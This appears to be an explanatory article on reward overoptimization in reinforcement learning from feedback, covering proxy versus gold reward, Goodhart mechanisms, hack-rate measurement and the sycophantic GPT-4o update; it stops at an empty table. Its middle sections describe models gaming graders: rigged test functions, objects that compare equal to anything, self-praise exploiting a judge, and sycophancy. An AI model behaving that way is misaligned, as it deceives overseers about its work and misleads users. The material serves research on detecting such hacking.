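# Proxy Reward Rising While True Reward Falls in Long Reinforcement Learning from Feedback

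## What proxy reward and true reward are, and how training separates them

Reinforcement learning from feedback is a stage of language model training in which the model writes responses, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly graded responses more likely. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after training to imitate example answers. Developers first used it to make models follow instructions and answer in a tone people like. More recently, they have also used it to make models better at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

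No formula captures what makes an answer helpful or a piece of code maintainable, so training maximises a measurable grade that usually goes along with those qualities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Early in a run, the grade and the quality tend to rise together, but later the grade can keep rising while the quality stalls and then drops. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. Most people know it in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

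### The training loop

A training step begins with a batch of prompts, such as coding problems or users' questions. The current model writes one or more responses to each prompt. A scorer gives each response a numerical score, and an update rule changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The next step starts from the updated model, and a long run repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

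The policy is the model being trained. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy. When the model uses tools, the rollout is the whole trajectory of messages, commands and results. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at a given training step.

Two update rules are common in this literature. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict a rollout's score and reinforces rollouts that score higher than predicted. It also limits how far a single update can move the policy from its recent version. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) omits the second network. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average, usually dividing the difference by the spread of the group's scores.

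Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding problem, scoring 1 if an attempt passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If only one passes, the group average is 0.125, so the passing attempt scores 0.875 above average and each of the others 0.125 below. The update then strongly reinforces whatever the passing attempt did, and does so equally if it passed by exploiting a flaw in the tests. If all eight get the same score, every difference from the average is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

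### Proxy reward, true reward and gold reward

Proxy reward is the score that training maximises. It commonly comes from a reward model, a language-model judge or a verifier. A reward model is a network that developers train on pairs of responses, with the better one labelled, so that it can score any response with a single number. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that grades a response by following given instructions. A verifier, such as a test suite or an answer checker, is a program (or sometimes a judge) that decides whether an output earns reward.

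*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), identifies a different weakness in each source of reward. A reward model reduces varied, context-dependent preferences to one number, so it keeps rewarding features that often won approval in the preference data, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, regardless of the quality of the content. A judge has the blind spots and linguistic biases of its underlying model. An answer checker is objective but checks only the final answer, so it gives full marks to a correct answer whether it came from sound reasoning or a guess.

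True reward is how well the output does what the developers intended, whether or not anyone can measure it. Nobody can measure it on every rollout during training, so experimenters choose a measurement that is better than the proxy but takes more labor or compute, and use it only to monitor the run, not to train the model. This measurement, called the gold reward, can come from human ratings, hidden tests, or a much larger reward model. The proxy-gold gap is proxy reward minus gold reward at a given point in training, with both on a common scale.

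Proxy and true reward must be put on a common scale before they can be compared, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, set the variance of the gold scores to one, and rescaled the proxy scores to match the gold model's strength of preference on validation pairs.

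One of their examples shows the gap on a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" It uses best-of-n, which involves no training and simply samples n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With n at 10, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n at 100, the winner was a sentence about the swirling air of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. By n = 30,000, the winner was an answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

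So the gold model ranked the pothole above the sponge, the correct answer to the riddle. Scores on a single prompt vary widely, and the regular curves in this research appear only in averages over many prompts, but the example shows that gold reward is itself a stand-in for what people actually want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their design, which captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels but not the one between the labels and what people want.

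### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Researchers often plot reward against the distance the policy has travelled, in place of the number of training steps. The distance is the KL divergence from a reference policy, a fixed model that is usually the starting checkpoint. For a policy π and a reference policy π₀,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y to a prompt. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In practice one samples rollouts from the policy and averages the log of the probability ratio. Suppose the starting model opens one answer in ten with a compliment and the trained model opens half of them that way. Counting that feature alone, the divergence is 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats.

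The standard formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives the KL divergence for best-of-n without any sampling. It is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning produces far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in reward, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods. A change unrelated to the reward still adds to the divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding few nats. KL works well as a measure within a single method. Many training recipes also subtract the divergence, multiplied by a coefficient beta, from the reward. This term is called the KL penalty.

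### Overoptimization is not overfitting

Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy past the point where true reward peaks. It is related to overfitting and easy to confuse with it. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as the special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples.

Overfitting and overoptimization show up differently and need different remedies. An overfitted policy has learned peculiarities of its training prompts, so its proxy reward is high on those prompts and poor on new ones. An overoptimized policy has become better at earning proxy reward in general, including on prompts that never occurred in training. If a team uses the same reward model to score responses to held-out prompts, it will catch overfitting but miss overoptimization, because proxy reward rises on both the training and held-out prompts while gold reward falls. Adding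 more prompts helps against overfitting but does little against overoptimization, which comes from errors in the reward model. Detecting overoptimization requires a second measurement whose errors differ from the proxy's.

### When the proxy's error is only noise

The simplest model of an imperfect proxy is true reward plus independent random error. Suppose true reward and error both follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. A high proxy score can come from high true reward or from a large positive error, and because the two vary equally, each accounts for half the score on average. Responses with a proxy score of 2 therefore have an expected true reward of 1, and those with a proxy score of 4 have an expected true reward of 2.

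Gao and colleagues give the general rule. With both means at zero,

expected true reward = proxy reward × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)).

If true reward and the error have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward comes with half a point of true reward. If the error has three times the variance of true reward, each extra point comes with a quarter of a point. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart and regard it as unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error.

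In this model, the gap between proxy and true reward widens indefinitely, from 1 point at a proxy score of 2 to 2 points at a proxy score of 4. True reward still increases, only more slowly than the proxy, so a widening gap doesn't prove that quality is falling.

If true reward and the proxy's error are jointly Gaussian, expected true reward is a linear function of proxy reward even when the error is correlated with true reward. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the slope as (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of true reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Because the relationship is linear, expected true reward cannot rise and then fall as proxy reward increases. The slope is negative only if a + c is negative, which would mean that the proxy was negatively correlated with true reward from the start.

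Their second result is that, among outputs above a proxy threshold, the correlation between proxy and true reward shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, even while true reward keeps increasing. They call this case benign. With both variances at one and no covariance, the correlation is roughly 1.4 divided by the threshold for large thresholds. For anyone monitoring a run, a shrinking correlation among the top-scoring rollouts is therefore weak evidence that true reward is declining.

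### Why true reward can fall

Gao and colleagues did measure gold scores that rose and then fell, so they inferred that either the noise in their proxies must break the simple model's assumptions or some other mechanism must be at work.

Noise alone can make true reward fall if the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the error is independent of true reward and light-tailed, like a bell curve, true reward can grow without limit as optimisation pressure increases. When the error is heavy-tailed and true reward is not, the highest proxy scores go almost entirely to outputs with extreme errors, and the average true reward of the selected outputs falls back to that of the base policy. With independent error, selection cannot push the average below that level, because a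 better response is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear a given proxy threshold.

This may not account for much of the decline. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. A pass/fail verifier cannot produce extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues also think the errors are probably not independent of true reward in practice, which points to a different explanation.

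Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the outputs into a region where the relation between proxy and true reward no longer holds. Their example is answer length. If longer answers are always better in the preference data, the reward model scores longer answers higher with no upper limit, and training makes answers longer than any in the data, to a point where more length stops helping. They report seeing policies that wrote very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

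Manheim and Garrabrant explain that a simple curve can hide the problem by fitting well where the data lie, because the terms it omits are small there. Selection then moves the outputs to where those terms are large. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation. It describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

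In an invented example, an answer is L hundred words longer than the starting model's typical answer, and its true reward is 4L − L². The preference data cover only values of L from 0 to 1, where the straight line 3L is never wrong by more than 0.25, so a reward model that has learned this line will do very well in validation. At L = 2, the proxy reward is 6 and the true reward is 4, its maximum. At L = 4, the proxy reward has risen to 12 and the true reward has fallen back to 0, even though the preference data contained no wrong labels or noise.

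True reward falls in such a case, instead of levelling off, because extra length has drawbacks that the proxy omits. Gao and colleagues see a similarity to a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which optimising a proxy that leaves out some of the features that matter leads, under certain conditions, to unlimited loss. When features compete for a scarce resource, such as the reader's time or the space in a response, increasing the rewarded feature reduces the unrewarded ones, and further optimisation continues to reduce them.

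In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does not help achieve the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form by tying the largest errors to the worst outputs. In their example, true reward averages 1 before selection. With one choice of parameters, it drops to about 0.01 among outputs that score ten times the smallest possible error. The construction is artificial, but the same dependence also occurs in practice. A reward hack, an output that earns high proxy reward while failing the intended task, often has a large error because it skips the task.

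The last two mechanisms on Manheim and Garrabrant's list are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't produce it. If informative answers tend to be long, for example, a proxy may reward length, so padding an answer raises its score without adding information. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals works against the measure. Gao and colleagues interpreted this as a policy actively manipulating its proxy, and set it aside in 2022 because their models weren't capable of it. Wang and colleagues have since devoted a class of their taxonomy to policies that rewrite tests or tamper with logs and other scoring channels.

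### When a proxy can rise at true reward's expense

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical answer to how common safe proxies are. It calls two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite order. Switching from one of these policies to the other then raises expected proxy reward and lowers expected true reward.

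In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds one point of true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a plan that scores higher than another on it never has lower true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (one point of true reward) above cleaning the other two rooms (two points).

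The robot has eight fixed plans, but a language model's policy consists of probabilities that training can shift by any small amount. For policy sets of that kind, Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. Two such functions are like tilted planes above the same ground. Unless they tilt the same way or one is flat, some step leads up on one and down on the other. Considering only policies that score near the top of the proxy does not help, because such a step still exists among them. If the list of policies is finite and at least two behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking.

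This shows that for practically every proxy in use, some change in policy would raise proxy reward and lower true reward. Whether training makes such a change has to be determined empirically, and the paper calls hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, although a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward is rarely a concern.

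Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the standard too strict to be useful. They start from how designers choose proxies. Average traffic speed, for example, seems a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two go together in ordinary driving. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with true reward under some base policy, and say hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks that correlation and leaves true reward below the base policy's level. The correlation requirement excludes reward functions that nobody would use as a proxy, such as true reward with its sign reversed. However, the threshold for hacking is lenient enough that a run can be overoptimised, with true reward well past its peak, and not count as hacking because it still beats the model it started from.

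### A schematic run

In the invented length example, training adds 50 words to the average answer every 100 steps. The starting policy scores zero on both scales.

| Training step | Words added | Proxy reward | True reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 300 | 150 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 200 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 500 | 250 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 600 | 300 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
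| 800 | 400 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Up to step 200, both rewards rise together, and the proxy looks trustworthy. Between steps 200 and 500, true reward levels off while the proxy climbs as steadily as before. True reward peaks at step 400, so that checkpoint is the best one. After step 500, true reward falls, with no sign of the change in the proxy column, and by step 800 all the gain in true reward is gone. The run would count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition only after step 800.

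Onset is the training step at which the gap first crosses a stated threshold, and it depends heavily on the threshold. Here, a threshold of half a point puts onset near step 270, and a threshold of 2 points puts it at step 400. When the problem is distinct reward hacks, researchers often define onset by the hack rate instead, which is the share of sampled rollouts that are hacks.

Real runs are less smooth. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 and 2022, in Atari games and other simulated environments, in which true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising. Some runs never reach the falling phase. Training may end first, or the proxy's error may behave like plain noise over the whole range the policy visits, in which case true reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy. In the 2022 experiments, Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote flawed proxies for nine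 settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

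## How to measure true reward during training

A formula gave the true reward at every step of the schematic run, but in a real run someone has to estimate it by scoring saved checkpoints with a gold measure. The scoring must be frequent enough to show a peak and precise enough for the peak to be trusted. The available measures differ in cost and in how many of the proxy's errors they share.

### Fresh human comparisons

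The most direct method is to ask people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the rigorous version, in which researchers save snapshots of the policy during training, including the starting one, and have crowdworkers compare their answers. These comparisons give each snapshot an Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess that reflects how often its answers win.

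Human win rates can go on the same scale as the proxy, because a reward model's scores amount to predictions about comparisons. In the usual model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the reward model's score. Suppose the reward model scores a checkpoint's answers 1.5 points above the starting model's. It thereby predicts that people will prefer the checkpoint's answers 82% of the time. If they do so only 70% of the time, their preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.85, and the proxy-gold gap is 0.65. When Bai and colleagues compared snapshots this way, crowdworkers saw large improvements during training, but the Elo scores did not match the reward model's predictions.

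Labeling enough comparisons is expensive. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 comparisons for each pair of checkpoints. The labels may also arrive after the run has ended.

Human judges make mistakes too. Gao and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Judges also disagree with one another. Bai and colleagues relabelled one set of comparisons themselves, and their largest reward model agreed with them slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although they suspected the set was unrepresentative.

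### A larger reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues needed gold scores at many points in many runs, and human labellers would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter gold model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. Their policies were GPT-3 models, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained for two passes on human-written example answers. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one always counted as preferred.

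This gave them 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these and kept the other 10,000 to test how well each proxy predicted new labels. They left out two even smaller proxies because these did little better than chance. They then optimised against one proxy at a time, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. PPO ran without a KL penalty in all but one set of experiments.

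Always preferring the answer with the higher score made the labels less noisy but discarded information about how strongly the gold model preferred it. The proxies therefore learned the right order on the wrong scale, and the team had to rescale their scores. Otherwise, a proxy that ranked every answer perfectly but gave scores twice as large as the gold model's would show a gap as big as the gold reward itself. The team recentred and rescaled the scores after the experiments, so others with saved scores can do the same.

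Scoring another checkpoint with a gold model takes only computing time, so Gao and colleagues could trace gold reward as it rose and fell. The method is harder to use in production because a team with a better reward model will usually want to train on it, and doing so leaves the team without a gold measure.

It takes less work to check the proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons before training and trust the proxy if its accuracy is high. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this approach with ten reward models, each trained on preference data with a different share of the labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which made 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the ratio of the gold reward gained from training on the proxy to the gold reward gained from training on the gold model.

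Held-out accuracy predicted this ratio, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But policies trained on proxies of similar accuracy reached quite different gold rewards. Accuracy can help a team choose between reward models, but it cannot show how far a particular run has gone wrong.

### A second reward model trained on held-out preferences

A team that has only its own preference data can estimate true reward by splitting the data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. Bai and colleagues did this, training policies against the "train" models and scoring them throughout with the "test" models, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case, the two scores agreed closely early in training and later diverged, with the test score lower. The drawback is that each reward model learns from only half the data.

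More recently, *Dataset Featurization* (2025) applied a similar check to best-of-n on two public preference datasets. The two models' scores diverged only at high n on HH-RLHF, but from about n = 4 on SHP. An amount of optimisation that is safe on one dataset may therefore not be safe on another.

Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive because the train and test models may fail in the same ways. Suppose the proxy's score is T + S + E₁ and the test model's is T + S + E₂, where T is true reward, S is the error the models share, and E₁ and E₂ are the errors specific to each. The difference between the scores is E₁ − E₂, which leaves out the shared error. Training against the proxy pushes up both S and E₁, because both raise the proxy's score, but there is no particular reason for E₂ to rise.

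Suppose that since the start of a run, true reward has fallen by 0.5, the error shared by both reward models has grown by 2, and the proxy's own error has grown by 1. The proxy has then risen by 2.5 and the second model's score by 1.5. The gap between the two models is 1, while the gap between the proxy and true reward is 3. The run also looks healthy, because the second model's score, which is used as the gold score, is rising. A large gap between two reward models is therefore good evidence that the policy is exploiting the proxy, but a small gap is only weak evidence that it isn't.

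Splitting the data at random removes errors that depend on which comparisons landed in which half, but not errors that come from the labellers or their instructions. If the labellers favoured confident answers, both models will learn to favour them. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models could keep their synthetic results from carrying over to real settings.

A language-model judge used to measure true reward can miss the damage from reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a training environment that adds a known bias to a judge's score. In one run, answers containing self-praise earned a bonus of 0.5. The resulting model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, against 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But it scored higher on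 Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors the same habits. The two-point difference could be noise, but a team using Arena-Hard to measure true reward would have seen no decline.

### Hidden tests and exact oracles

For code, the usual gold measure is a set of tests that the policy cannot see or influence. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming-contest problems with an incomplete test suite as the proxy and the complete suite as gold. Both scores are the fraction of tests passed. Once the tests exist, they take little compute to run on every checkpoint, but they cover only what the test writers thought to check and usually don't measure whether the code is readable.

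Adding tests does not help if the hack defeats the testing method itself. One hack in these experiments returned an object that compares as equal to anything, which would pass every added test that relies on an ordinary equality check. The gold suite therefore has to run where the submitted code cannot affect the comparison, the exit status or the test files.

An exact oracle is a program that computes true reward without error, which is possible for some puzzles. For example, if the task is to reach a target number by combining given numbers, a program can evaluate the expression and check that it uses only those numbers. Countdown-Code, a test environment for coding hacks, uses this kind of puzzle. The method only works for narrow tasks, and success on them may not carry over to open-ended work.

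In CHERRL, the experimenters add the bonus to the judge's score themselves, so they know exactly how much of each score comes from the bonus. The judge's score without the bonus is still an imperfect measure of quality.

### From scores to a gap, a hack rate and an onset

To track the gap between proxy and gold scores, a team chooses a fixed set of held-out prompts before the run. At regular intervals, it saves a checkpoint, samples answers to those prompts with the same settings each time, and gives each answer both scores. It then puts the scores on a common scale, subtracts the gold score from the proxy score for each answer, and averages the differences. In CHERRL, where the bonus is 0.5, an average gap of 0.10 means that about one answer in five earned the bonus.

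An average cannot distinguish many slightly flawed answers from a few outright fakes. Beigi and colleagues therefore sort each solution by its two scores:

| Class | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Narrow | 0.8 or more | between 0.1 and 0.8 |
| Hack | 0.8 or more | below 0.1 |
| Ordinary failure | below 0.8 | any |

Suppose a problem has 10 proxy tests and 50 gold tests. A program that passes 9 proxy tests and 45 gold tests is robust. One that passes 9 proxy tests but only 20 gold tests is narrow, and one that passes all 10 proxy tests but only 2 gold tests is a hack. A program that passes only 5 proxy tests is an ordinary failure, regardless of its gold score.

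The hack rate is the share of solutions in the hack class, and it can differ noticeably from the gap between the proxy and gold pass rates. Late in the main run, 86% of solutions passed the proxy and 12% passed gold, a gap of 74 points, while the hack rate levelled off near 65%. If the pass rates use the same 0.8 cut-off, most of the remaining 9 points are narrow solutions, which may be honest attempts that miss difficult cases.

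Sorting by score requires no knowledge of how the hack works. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) also examines what the code does. In one of its environments, the model can write its own test function and have the grader run it. The paper counts a solution as a hack if that function is rigged, for example to accept a placeholder that always returns zero, even when the solution is right. Sorting by the two scores would class such a correct solution as robust.

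The rule for hard-coded answers is stricter. A program counts as a hack only if it passes every example shown in the prompt and none of the other tests. This avoids labelling genuine but incomplete solutions as hacks, but it also misses programs that memorise the examples and pass one other test by luck. Hack rates from different studies are comparable only if the labelling rules match.

Measuring when hacking begins also requires choosing a threshold. Beigi and colleagues date the onset of sustained hacking from the first checkpoint where the hack rate reaches 0.25 and stays there for a second evaluation, which was about step 164 in their main run. A threshold of 0.40 would put onset near step 180, and with a threshold of 0.70 the run would have no onset. Deng and colleagues use a threshold of 0.50. When a run never reaches it, they record the run's last step as the onset, which makes the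 average onset look earlier than it is.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the thresholds matter in CHERRL. They required an average gap of at least 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and, at the same time, the rewarded habit in at least 15, 20, 25 or 30% of the top-scoring answers. They smoothed both measures over five steps and found the onset for all 12 combinations of thresholds. The runs used VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, or HealthBench, a set of health questions.

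| Tasks and rewarded habit | Most common onset | Range | Width in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |

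In four of the six runs, the threshold hardly matters because the habit became dominant within a few steps. In the three-part format run, the habit spread gradually, so a single onset date would be misleading. Reporting the range alongside the date shows whether the habit spread quickly or gradually.

The onset also varies when the same recipe is repeated. Deng and colleagues trained each of eight recipes (combinations of starting model, prompt order and training settings) ten times. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the prediction was off by 24% on average. The onset in a single run is therefore only a rough guide to when the same recipe will fail next time.

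### Sampling error

Beigi and colleagues set aside 450 problems for validation, and the gold pass rate in their main run peaked at 0.49. If each problem is either passed or failed, the standard error of a pass rate p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 2.4 percentage points here. They give partial credit, which reduces the variation, so their standard error is at most about 2.4 points.

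If two checkpoints have independent errors of this size, the standard error of their difference is √2 times larger, or about 3.3 points. Their measured scores must differ by 1.96 times that, about 6.5 points, to be distinguishable at 95% confidence. A policy could lose 5 points of true reward after its peak, and the measurement might well miss it.

Testing both checkpoints on the same problems helps a great deal. Some problems are hard for every checkpoint and others are easy for all of them, and this variation cancels when one compares results problem by problem. In the notation of *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), where A and B are the two checkpoints' scores on a problem,

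Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Suppose one checkpoint solves 49% of the 450 problems and a later one solves 45%. On 7% of the problems only the earlier checkpoint succeeds, on 3% only the later one does, and on the rest both succeed or both fail. The paired standard error is √((0.07 + 0.03 − 0.04²)/450), or about 1.5 points, so the 4-point drop is 2.7 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. Treating the two checkpoints' results as independent gives a standard error of 3.3 points, which makes the same drop only 1.2 standard errors. An unpaired comparison would need about five times as many problems to be as precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing question-level differences whenever two models answer the same questions.

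The same method applies to the gap between proxy and gold reward. Both rewards are measured on the same answers, so the standard error of the gap should be computed from the spread of the per-answer differences.

Sampling several answers per problem also reduces noise, but by less than if the answers were all independent. Suppose half the variance in pass/fail results comes from differences between problems and half from luck in sampling. Going from one answer to ten on each of 450 problems then reduces the standard error from 2.4 points to about 1.7. Treating the 4,500 answers as independent would understate it as 0.7. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing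 found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Sampling error also makes the onset of hacking uncertain, by roughly the error in the hack rate divided by how fast the rate is rising. A hack rate of 25% measured on 450 problems, with one answer each, has a 95% margin of about 4 points. In Beigi and colleagues' run, the rate was rising by about 0.9 points a step, so the onset is uncertain by 4 or 5 steps. If the rate had been rising a tenth as fast, the uncertainty would be over 40 steps. Choosing the checkpoint with the best measured result out of many adds a separate bias, because that result is partly luck.

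### A missing measure: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

More samples do not help if nobody measures the quality that is getting worse. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

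OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets before release, were generally positive, including those for behaviour. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. However, some of the expert testers who try each model by hand had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the positive evaluations and A/B tests, chose to launch, and later said that decision was wrong.

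The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests relied partly on the same ratings, so they probably shared some of the proxy's error. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

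OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It published no training curves, so outsiders cannot tell when the problem began or whether true reward peaked during the run. After the withdrawal, OpenAI started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

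## How true reward declines against a learned reward model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) measured how quality changes as a policy is optimised further against a reward model. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), using a reward model that had learned from people's choices between pairs of summaries. They trained several policies with PPO against an early version of this reward model, each with a different KL penalty, so that some optimised the reward lightly and others very heavily. Human labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the people who wrote the posts.

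Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation against the reward model. With heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labellers liked the summaries less. At the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with labellers' preferences, meaning labellers tended to prefer the summaries it scored lower.

With a penalty coefficient of 0.10, the policy drifted 3.8 nats from the starting model. With 0.07 it drifted 9.4 nats, and with 0.05 it drifted 19.0. The researchers also reproduce summaries from a policy that had drifted 250 nats. Their two final policies, trained with a later reward model, drifted 14 and 18 nats. The one that drifted 18 nats was the smaller, with 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

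Each point on this curve is a separately trained policy, not a checkpoint from one long run. The curve shows how quality changes with the strength of optimisation, but not how many steps the decline takes.

Stiennon and colleagues also looked for specific errors in their reward models. They added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the question about two-thirds of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred it about a quarter of the time. A policy trained against the smaller model could raise its score by adding the question to every summary.

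The larger reward model agreed with labellers on 70% of pairs of summaries from the starting model, but on only 62% of pairs from the trained policy. Labellers also agreed with one another less on the trained policy's summaries (60%, against 71% for the starting model's), which suggests that part of the drop occurred because those pairs were harder to tell apart.

### The fitted laws and their peaks

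With a large reward model in place of labellers, Gao and colleagues collected enough points to fit formulas to curves of this kind. They plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. KL grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy, so its square root behaves like a distance. For best-of-n, gold reward R followed

R = d(a − b·d),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

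R = d(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b are fitted and take different values in the two formulas. Roughly, a sets how much gold reward each unit of distance adds, and b sets how quickly that gain shrinks as distance grows. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, with a slope greater than a. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference in slope as regressional Goodhart (selection for noise) and attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart (outputs unlike the reward model's training data).

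The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2b·d, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). The reward returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the peak distance and therefore four times the peak KL. Because KL grows only logarithmically with n, quadrupling it can take far more than four times as many samples. For example, if gold reward peaks at 2 nats (n = 19), it falls back to the starting policy's level at 8 nats (n of about 8,100).

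For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at

d = exp(a/b − 1),

and putting this back into the formula gives a peak height of b times that distance. The reward returns to zero when log d = a/b. That is e, or about 2.7, times the peak distance, and e², or about 7.4, times the peak KL.

With the invented values a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, a/b is 3, so the true reward peaks at d = e² and returns to zero at d = e³.

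| KL (nats) | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
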